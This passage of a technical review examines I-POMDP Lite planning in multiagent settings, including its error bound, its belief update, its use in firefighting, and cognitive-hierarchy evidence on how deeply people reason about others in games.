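The proof also assumes that $i$ updates its belief using $j$'s true strategy, which $i$ does not know. A standard argument avoids this and gives a tighter result. At each step, the predicted and true probabilities of $j$'s actions differ by at most $|A_j|\varepsilon_p$ in total. Adding up the effect on all later rewards limits the loss to

$$\frac{2|A_j|\varepsilon_p R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

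or $2{,}400\,\varepsilon_p R_{max}$ in this game. This is informative for errors below about 0.017, which is still a demanding standard for predicting a person. Hoang and Low's broader conclusion survives: the guaranteed loss shrinks in proportion to the prediction error.

### Does the planner see what $j$ did?

In an I-POMDP, $i$ may not see $j$'s actions, but Hoang and Low's planning equation treats $i$ as if it did. The next belief, $b'$, depends on both $a_j$ and $o_i$, and the sum over $a_j$ lies outside $V_n$, so the plan can continue differently after each of $j$'s actions. Their count of possible vectors agrees with this reading, since it raises the number of old vectors to the power $|A_j||\Omega_i|$. That exponent is 24 in the smaller game and would be 8 if the planner saw only its own observations.

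The difference can be large because $j$ sees the state and its actions reveal it. In a hypothetical tiger game, the tiger never moves, and $j$ always walks to the side with the prize instead of opening doors. Agent $i$ starts with no idea where the tiger is, listens once and then makes its last move. Under the published equation, $i$ sees where $j$ went and opens the correct door, for a total of $-1 + 10 = 9$. If $i$ cannot see $j$, the one growl it heard leaves it only 85% sure where the tiger is, so its best last move is to listen again, for a total of $-2$.

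For an unseen $j$, the belief update has to average over $j$'s actions:

$$b'(s') = \beta\, O_i(s',a_i,o_i) \sum_s b(s) \sum_{a_j} \Pr(a_j \mid s)\, T(s,a_i,a_j,s')$$

Zhang and Doshi (2022) write the update this way in *sIPOMDPLite-Net*. The correction doesn't make planning harder, since it leaves fewer branches to plan for. *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* states that I-POMDP Lite does not require $i$ to observe the other agents' actions, but repeats the version of the update that depends on them. That paper's search algorithm avoids the problem because its tree branches only on $i$'s own actions and observations.

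Hoang and Low do not say whether the players in their experiments saw each other's moves. If the I-POMDP Lite player saw the other player's moves, it had information that the I-POMDP model does not provide, which could explain part of its lead. If it did not see them, it planned as if it would get more information than it could.

### What the model gives up

An I-POMDP Lite planner cannot represent a $j$ that is mistaken or unsure about the physical state. It therefore has no reason to hide, bluff, or act before $j$ has found out what is happening. For example, a driver who slows down because the other driver looks confused does not fit the model. The modelled $j$ has the same limitation, since it believes that $i$ sees everything.

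The ordinary two-agent tiger game shows how much this can reduce $i$'s reward. If $j$ could see where the tiger was, it would open the prize door at every step, so I-POMDP Lite predicts that the tiger will move at every step. Each growl is then evidence only of the tiger's latest position, and $i$'s belief never goes beyond 0.85. Since opening a door requires a belief of at least 0.9, $i$ listens forever and loses 1 at each step. The real $j$ is listening too, and a planner that accounted for this could safely combine two or three growls. Agent $i$ cannot infer that $j$ is listening from the absence of creaks, because the observation function in I-POMDP Lite does not depend on $j$'s action. To include creaks, a modeller would have to add $j$'s last action to the physical state.

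Overestimating $j$'s senses is cautious when $j$ is a rival who would use better information to do harm, but dangerous when $i$ relies on $j$ to notice something. Suppose $i$ drives towards a junction where a hedge may hide it from another driver. I-POMDP Lite assumes that the other driver sees $i$'s car, and may predict that the driver will stop. With the penalties used earlier, 1 for waiting and 100 for a crash, $i$ should wait if there is more than a 1% chance that the other driver fails to see it and keeps going.

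These weaknesses may help explain why I-NTMCP, which does track $j$'s beliefs, found better policies than I-POMDP Lite.

I-POMDP Lite also never updates its estimate of how deeply $j$ reasons, because the probabilities $p(l)$ are fixed before planning starts and the belief covers only physical states. Suppose a level-2 driver sees the other car go at the junction, which only a level-1 driver would do. At the next junction, the level-2 driver still gives levels 0 and 1 equal probability. Adding $j$'s level to the state would fix this and multiply the number of states by only $k$. In Hoang and Low's zero-sum games, the planner was given the opponent's level, so their claim of robustness concerns what the opponent can observe, not how deeply it reasons.

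Hoang and Low left learning $p(l)$ to future work and suggested using the method in their companion paper, *A General Framework for Interacting Bayes-Optimally* (2013). A common way to learn another agent's behaviour is to count its actions separately in each state. In the companion paper, they point out that these counts give the planner no information about states it has not visited, which matters when there are thousands of states. Their method instead uses prior knowledge of how the agent's behaviour is structured, so that what $i$ sees in one state informs its predictions in others. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) also combines models at several levels with Bayesian inference, and gives each modelled agent some probability of choosing a suboptimal action.

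### Fighting fires with a simpler model of others

I-POMDP Lite has been most useful where there are many other agents and their beliefs matter less than their abilities. In *Individual Planning in Open and Typed Agent Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Eck and colleagues apply it to firefighting units that leave when they run out of water or chemicals and return later. With $N$ agents and $l$ levels, a planner has to solve $(N-1)l$ models of the others, which is only 98 models for 50 agents and two levels.

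The units cannot communicate, so the planner has to infer who has left. Chandrasekaran and colleagues include each unit's remaining supplies in the physical state. If $i$ expects a fire to shrink but sees it burn as strongly as before, its belief shifts towards states in which its neighbour has run out of supplies and stopped working. This inference comes one step late, so the planner also learns how quickly the others use their supplies and predicts their departures. I-POMDP Lite can therefore handle hidden facts about $j$ other than $j$'s beliefs.

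*Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* combines the model with tree search for groups of up to 50 agents, which have as many as $1.27 \times 10^{30}$ joint actions. To estimate the share of 50 neighbours choosing each action with 95% confidence, the planner needs to model 34 of them for an error of at most 0.1, or 18 for an error of at most 0.2, and extrapolate to the rest.

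With 5 to 20 seconds of planning, the method earned more reward than a nested-MDP agent in four of five firefighting problems and about the same in the other. Modelling fewer neighbours improved the results in all but the simplest problem, because it left time for more simulations. I-PBVI produced no usable plan for 10 agents after almost a week. The comparison with the nested-MDP agent overstates the benefit of planning under uncertainty, because the new planner also reasoned one level deeper, while the nested-MDP agent treated its neighbours as random.

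The paper also extends Hoang and Low's loss bound, replacing the number of $j$'s actions with the number of possible sets of action counts. The test problems have between 15,256 and 9,662,576 such sets. Even with 15,256, the bound is uninformative unless the error in each set's probability is below about 0.00007.

Zhang and Doshi's *sIPOMDPLite-Net* builds the model into a neural network. It learns by imitating an I-POMDP Lite planner on small grids where two robots search for gold behind doors and affect each other only when one of them finds it. During training the network receives $j$'s actual action, because predictions from a half-trained model of $j$ could mislead the rest of the network. Zhang (2021), in *sIPOMDPLite-net*, a thesis on the same method, reports these success rates:

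| Test | I-POMDP Lite planner | Network |
|---|---|---|
| New 6 × 6 grids | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| 10 × 10 grids | 71.2% | 73.1% |
| 12 × 12 grids | 69.4% | 74.3% |
| Four maps of real buildings | 82% to 94% | 80% to 95% |

The network trained only on 6 × 6 grids, so some of what it learned carries over to larger ones. The planner it imitated used QMDP, which places no value on gathering information. This may be why the network could outperform it.

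I-POMDP Lite is unsuitable for planning communication. An agent sends a message to change what another agent believes, but I-POMDP Lite assumes that $j$ already sees everything, so $j$ can't learn anything from a message about the state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with Communication in Open Multiagent Systems*, by Kakarlapudi, Anil and colleagues, therefore returns to full I-POMDP models of the other firefighters, so that a firefighter can report that it is nearly out of supplies.

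In the richer model, a level-0 agent ignores messages because it does not model the sender, so a level-1 agent sees no point in sending any, and neither does any higher-level agent. Kakarlapudi and colleagues solve this by letting a level-0 agent treat each message as a direct sign of what the sender will do. In several of their firefighting problems, agents that could communicate earned significantly higher rewards, and they sent fewer messages when the penalty for sending them was larger.

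## How many levels of reasoning other agents use

Each extra level of nesting usually makes planning take more computation, and it is worth adding only if it leads agent $i$ to a better action. Whether it does depends largely on how deeply the other agent, $j$, reasons. In *Individual Decision-Making in Uncertain and Large-Scale Multi-Agent Environments*, Doshi and Goodie (2009) listed among their open questions how to choose a level without being arbitrary and how to allow for a $j$ that reasons more deeply than $i$. When $j$ is a person, experiments on games give part of the answer.

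### The cognitive hierarchy

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, classify players by how many steps of strategic thinking they do. A step-0 player chooses at random, and a step-1 player chooses the best response to random play. A step-$k$ player assumes that everyone else does fewer than $k$ steps, but has an accurate idea of the relative numbers of those simpler players. If $f(k)$ is the true share of players who do $k$ steps, and $g_k(h)$ is the share that a step-$k$ player believes do $h$ steps, then

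$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!}, \qquad g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)} \quad \text{for } h < k$$

The single parameter $\tau$ is the average number of steps. Across 60 estimates from individual games, its median was 1.55, and the middle half lay between 0.98 and 2.21.

The average varied a good deal between groups of people. In a guessing game, it was 3.7 for game theorists, 3.0 for students at Caltech, 1.6 for American high-school students and 1.0 for chief executives. In another version of the game, raising the stakes from \$1 to \$4 per person roughly doubled it. (For 24 sets of data on guessing games, the introduction gives a median of 1.61. The individual estimates show that 1.61 is the mean and the median is 1.30.)

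A level-0 agent in an I-POMDP corresponds to step 1, not step 0, because it already plans its best response to noise. An average of 1.5 steps is therefore only about half a level of nesting. The table uses that average to show how many people a planner's models can cover if the planner considers random play and every lower level. The last column repeats how much computation an exact solution needs with 50 models at each level.

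| Level of $i$ | People whose reasoning its models cover | POMDPs to solve at the bottom level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 50 |
| 2 | 81% | 2,500 |
| 3 | 93% | 125,000 |
| 4 | 98% | 6,250,000 |

I-POMDPs also assume that an agent never considers others who reason as deeply as it does. Camerer and colleagues make the same assumption, and their model fitted five sets of data worse when they relaxed it. *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions* (Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona, 2017) tested more directly whether people expect a mixture of opponents, by asking some participants to predict how others had played. People often expected a few naive players and some who would respond optimally to them.

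The cognitive hierarchy predicted choices better than Nash equilibrium in all five data sets on which Camerer and colleagues compared them. It failed badly in three individual games, where many people chose an equilibrium strategy that no number of steps of reasoning leads to. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on people's choices in more than 2,400 variations of a two-player game and found that the depth of reasoning depended on the context, so a single average depth describes people only crudely.

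Most of these games are simpler than the problems I-POMDPs are meant for, since each player chooses once and nothing about the world is hidden. In unpublished data on games where players had to infer hidden information from each other's signals, Camerer and colleagues found that players averaged less than one step of reasoning. They suggest that updating beliefs uses working memory that could otherwise go toward more steps. If so, people in a partially observable world may reason less deeply than the table indicates.

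### When another step changes the decision

In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick zero, but real groups usually average between 20 and 35. With $\tau = 1.5$, the cognitive hierarchy predicts an average of 33.5, so the winning number would be 22.3.

The next table compares players who expect a mix of opponents at lower steps of reasoning, in the right proportions, with players who expect every opponent to be exactly one step below them.

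| Steps | Guess, expecting a mixture | Distance from 22.3 | Guess, expecting one step lower | Distance from 22.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 11.0 | 33.3 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 26.7 | 4.3 | 22.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 23.9 | 1.6 | 14.8 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 22.8 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 0.1 | 6.6 | 15.7 |

For the player who expects a mixture, each further step helps, but less than the one before. The other player is almost exactly right at step 2, then gets worse, and by step 4 does worse than at step 1. In many I-POMDP papers, a level-$l$ agent considers only opponents at level $l-1$, so the planners also risk getting worse with more steps. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's original definition includes all the lower levels, which avoids this risk if the prior is about right.

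By default, Hoang and Low weight the lower levels equally in I-POMDP Lite, so a level-3 planner gives one third each to $j$'s levels 0, 1 and 2. A Poisson distribution with $\tau = 1.5$, normalized over these three levels, would give weights of about 0.28, 0.41 and 0.31. The average level is nearly the same in both cases, 1 with equal weights and about 1.03 with the Poisson weights.

In some games, reasoning beyond the first step doesn't change a player's choice. Suppose two players can each take a safe payoff of $x$ or join a project that pays 1 if both join and nothing otherwise. A step-1 player expects the other to join half the time, so it joins if $x$ is below 0.5. Players at every higher step make the same choice. Camerer and colleagues prove more generally that once a player at some step chooses a strategy that belongs to an equilibrium without randomisation, players at all higher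 steps choose it too.

In rock-paper-scissors, if level 0 always plays rock, level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors and level 3 plays rock again. Level 2 beats level 1 but loses to level 0, so a player who reasons one level too deep loses. If level 0 instead picks its moves at random, every reply does equally well and further levels have no value. The value of depth therefore depends on how the modeller defines level 0. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes a method called BELIEFS that infers the level-0 strategy from behaviour instead of fixing it in advance.

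Tests of planners also show uneven gains from adding levels. In Sonu's experiments with bounded controllers, the average reward in the tiger game rose by 2.0 from level 1 to level 2, but by less than 0.4 from level 2 to level 4. On the smaller drone grid, the average reward rose from 13 at level 1 to 50 at level 2. In *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information*, Ficici and Pfeffer found that more sophisticated models of people brought diminishing gains, while the computation required kept rising.

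### Sequential games against a programmed opponent

Prashant Doshi, Adam Goodie and colleagues studied people in games with several moves, which are closer to I-POMDP problems. At each position, the player whose turn it is can either stay, which ends the game, or move to the next position. Participants believed their opponent was human, but it was a program with a fixed depth of reasoning.

Here is an illustrative game of this kind, in which one player wins and the other loses.

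| Position | Who decides | $i$'s chance of winning if the game ends here |
|---|---|---|
| A | $i$ | 60% |
| B | $j$ | 40% |
| C | $i$ | 20% |
| D | nobody | 80% |

A "myopic" $j$ at B compares B only with C and moves on, because $i$'s chance of winning is lower at C. Then $i$ moves to D, where its chance is 80%. A "predictive" $j$ foresees that last move and stays at B. So $i$ should leave A if $j$ is myopic and stay if $j$ is predictive. Researchers call the myopic opponent level 0 and the predictive one level 1, so a participant who stays at A because they expect $j$ to look ahead is reasoning at level 2.

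*Modeling Human Recursive Reasoning* (Doshi, Qu and colleagues, 2012) reports that people mostly reasoned at level 1, and sometimes at level 2, when both players could gain or lose together. When the game was simpler and one player's gain was the other's loss, most participants expected a level-1 opponent and acted at level 2. Because the games differed in both competition and complexity, this comparison does not show which difference made people think further ahead.

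The label "level 0" is also questionable here. In an I-POMDP, a level-0 $j$ treats $i$'s actions as noise but can still plan several steps ahead. In the game above, such a $j$ would expect $i$ to stop at C or go on to D with equal probability, which gives $i$ an average chance of 50%. That is worse for $j$ than the 40% at B, so $j$ would stay, as a level-1 agent does. The myopic opponent moves because it looks only one step ahead. Games with different payoffs could separate the two explanations for staying. For example, if D were worth 50% to $i$, the level-0 $j$ would move and the level-1 $j$ would stay.

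People may reason more deeply when planning their own move than when predicting an opponent's, as Zhang, Hedden and Chia (2012) found in *Perspective-Taking and Depth of Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Sequential-Move Games*. People may also not reason about the opponent's mind at all. In matching pennies, *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents* often classified children and adults as using a strategy that reacts only to the previous round.

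### Fitting an I-POMDP to people's choices

Qu, Doshi and Goodie (2012), in *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games*, used I-POMDPs to describe how people play games long enough to reveal a third level of reasoning. Agent $i$ is the participant, who considers three models of the opponent: myopic (level 0), predictive (level 1) and "super-predictive" (level 2). An agent in a standard I-POMDP learns faster and chooses better than real people do, so Qu and colleagues changed the model in two places, as Doshi and others had done for shorter games in 2010.

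They weakened learning by raising the probability of each observation to a power $\gamma$ below 1:

$$b_i'(\theta_j) = \beta\, b_i(\theta_j)\, \Pr(o_i \mid \theta_j)^{\gamma}$$

They also replaced the choice of the best action with quantal response, the same kind of noisy choice as in the trust-game model. The probability of choosing an action with expected value $U$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda U}$, so a larger $\lambda$ means fewer mistakes.

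The fitted values of $\gamma$ were 0.164 for participants who faced a myopic opponent, 0.049 for a predictive one and 0.221 for a super-predictive one. With $\gamma = 0.049$, it takes about 20 observations to change a belief as much as a single observation should. The participants' values of $\lambda$ were between 3.3 and 3.9. With $\lambda = 3.5$, a person is about twice as likely to choose an action as an alternative worth 0.2 less.

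These values come from a version of the model in which participants also expect the opponent to make mistakes, with $\lambda = 1.959$. Without that expectation, the fitted values of $\gamma$ were 0.232, 0.079 and 0.357. In the illustrative game, expecting mistakes makes $j$'s move weaker evidence of its type. Suppose $i$ considers a myopic and a predictive $j$ equally likely, and sees $j$ move on from B. If neither type makes mistakes, the move proves that $j$ is myopic. If both make mistakes at this rate, and values are chances of winning, the myopic $j$ moves on with probability 0.60 and the predictive one with probability 0.31. The belief that $j$ is myopic then rises only to 0.66. With $\gamma = 0.164$ as well, it rises to 0.53.

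The table gives the mean squared error of each model in predicting how well participants chose, measured on data held back from the fitting.

| Model of the participant | Myopic opponent | Super-predictive opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.0041 | 0.4502 |
| Fictitious play with noisy choice | 0.0123 | 0.0082 |
| I-POMDP, participant makes mistakes | 0.0025 | 0.0008 |
| I-POMDP, both make mistakes | 0.0014 | 0.0009 |

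A version of fictitious play that gives more weight to recent moves did worse than the I-POMDPs, which supports the idea that these participants were reasoning about the opponent and not just counting its moves. The evidence is weaker for the myopic opponent, since random choice came close to the observed score. Qu and colleagues also fitted $\gamma$ and the participants' $\lambda$ separately for each type of opponent, so the fits do not show that one set of values would predict people facing a new opponent. Doshi, Qu and colleagues do not claim that their models describe how people think.

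### Second-order reasoning in a teaching task

An extra level can also help $i$ when people are cooperating with it. In the 2026 card-sorting study by Callaghan and colleagues, a level-2 computer learner tracked what its human teacher thought it knew. The researchers recruited 35 people and analysed the results of 30, each of whom taught this learner and two others that had no model of the teacher. One of those two gave two pieces of feedback instead of one at the moments the level-2 model would have chosen, and the other did so at random.

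After two-part feedback, people chose significantly more informative cards for the level-2 learner than for either of the others. After one-part feedback, the level-2 learner and the one that borrowed its timing both did better than the learner with random timing. The benefit therefore came partly from good timing and partly from what the learner said.

Teachers placed somewhat fewer cards with the level-2 learner than with the one that copied its timing, but the overall difference among the three learners was only marginally significant. Callaghan and colleagues found no significant difference in teaching time or in the teachers' confidence. Teachers rated the level-2 learner's feedback more useful (3.62, compared with 3.14 for each of the others), although many wrote that they could not tell the learners apart.

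The study left out a level-1 learner because it would have behaved just like a learner with no model of the teacher. It would have modelled what the teacher believed about the rule, but the teacher already knew the rule. In this task the first level of nesting did not help and the second did, so a planner that adds levels one at a time until one brings no gain may stop too early.

### Assuming the wrong depth

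In the illustrative game, underestimating and overestimating $j$ reduce $i$'s chance of winning by the same amount. If $i$ expects a myopic $j$ but meets a predictive one, it leaves A and its chance of winning falls from 60% to 40%. If it expects a predictive $j$ but meets a myopic one, it stays at A and misses the 80% chance it would have had by moving. Moving is better only if the probability that $j$ is myopic is above 0.5. A planner that considers both types can weigh these risks and learn from repeated games.

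Attributing more elaborate thoughts to others than they have, sometimes called over-mentalising, can hurt an agent in cooperation as well as competition. In the trust game, for example, an investor that expects a cunning trustee may mistake a fair return for bait and send less money.

Shallow models are easiest to justify when $j$ is a person, because few people reason through many levels and each additional level describes fewer of them. Shallow models also save computation, but how much depends on the solver. Interactive bounded policy iteration and I-POMDP Lite need not multiply the work at each level, so with them a level that is only occasionally useful may still be worth including.

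Trading programs and other artificial opponents have no such limit on working memory. If $j$ reasons more deeply than the planner, it can predict the planner's moves and manipulate its beliefs, for instance by behaving like a simpler type until the stakes are high. More observations do not correct the planner's beliefs about $j$, because its prior gives zero probability to $j$'s true model (the prior lacks a "grain of truth"). If the planner adds a level of reasoning, an opponent that reasons one level deeper still can exploit it in the same way.

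Nitay Alon, Peter Dayan and colleagues proposed a partial defence in *Detecting and Deterring Manipulation in a Cognitive Hierarchy* (2024). Their planner checks whether its observations look typical of any opponent it can model. If they do not, it stops relying on its models and switches to a fallback policy that makes exploitation less profitable. It can therefore react to an opponent that reasons more deeply than it can model, without understanding what that opponent is doing. It may also raise a false alarm when an honest opponent merely behaves oddly.

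### Limits other than depth

How deeply an agent reasons about others doesn't determine how far ahead it plans or how often it makes mistakes. Evans and Prokopenko (2021) separate two of these limits in their Quantal Hierarchy model, which has one parameter for how accurately players anticipate each other and another for how reliably they choose the best action. I-POMDPs can represent several kinds of limit, but only some of them belong in $j$'s frame.

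| Limit on $j$ | How an I-POMDP can represent it |
|---|---|
| Shallow reasoning | A lower nesting level for $j$'s belief |
| Short planning horizon | The optimality criterion in the frame |
| Poor senses | The observation function in the frame |
| Random mistakes | Quantal response in place of the best action, outside the standard frame |
| Slow or biased learning | Usually a change to $j$'s belief update, outside the standard frame |

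Biased learning can sometimes fit into the frame. Suppose $j$ underweights growls in the tiger game, with $\gamma = 0.5$. One growl then moves its belief from 0.5 to 0.70 instead of 0.85, as if $j$ thought its hearing was only 70% accurate. Agent $i$ can describe $j$ that way, but it has to use 85% to predict what $j$ hears and 70% to predict how $j$ updates its belief.

Observed behaviour often fits more than one of these explanations. A $j$ that moves on from B in the illustrative game may be looking only one step ahead, or it may have seen the danger and made a mistake. Rampal (2022) compared such explanations using a race game in which players alternate moves and can see everything. A model in which people look only a limited distance ahead, and are unsure how far their opponents look, explained the data better than models of noisy choices or of levels that change with experience. In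 such games, a planner may gain more by considering several horizons for $j$ than by adding a level of nesting.
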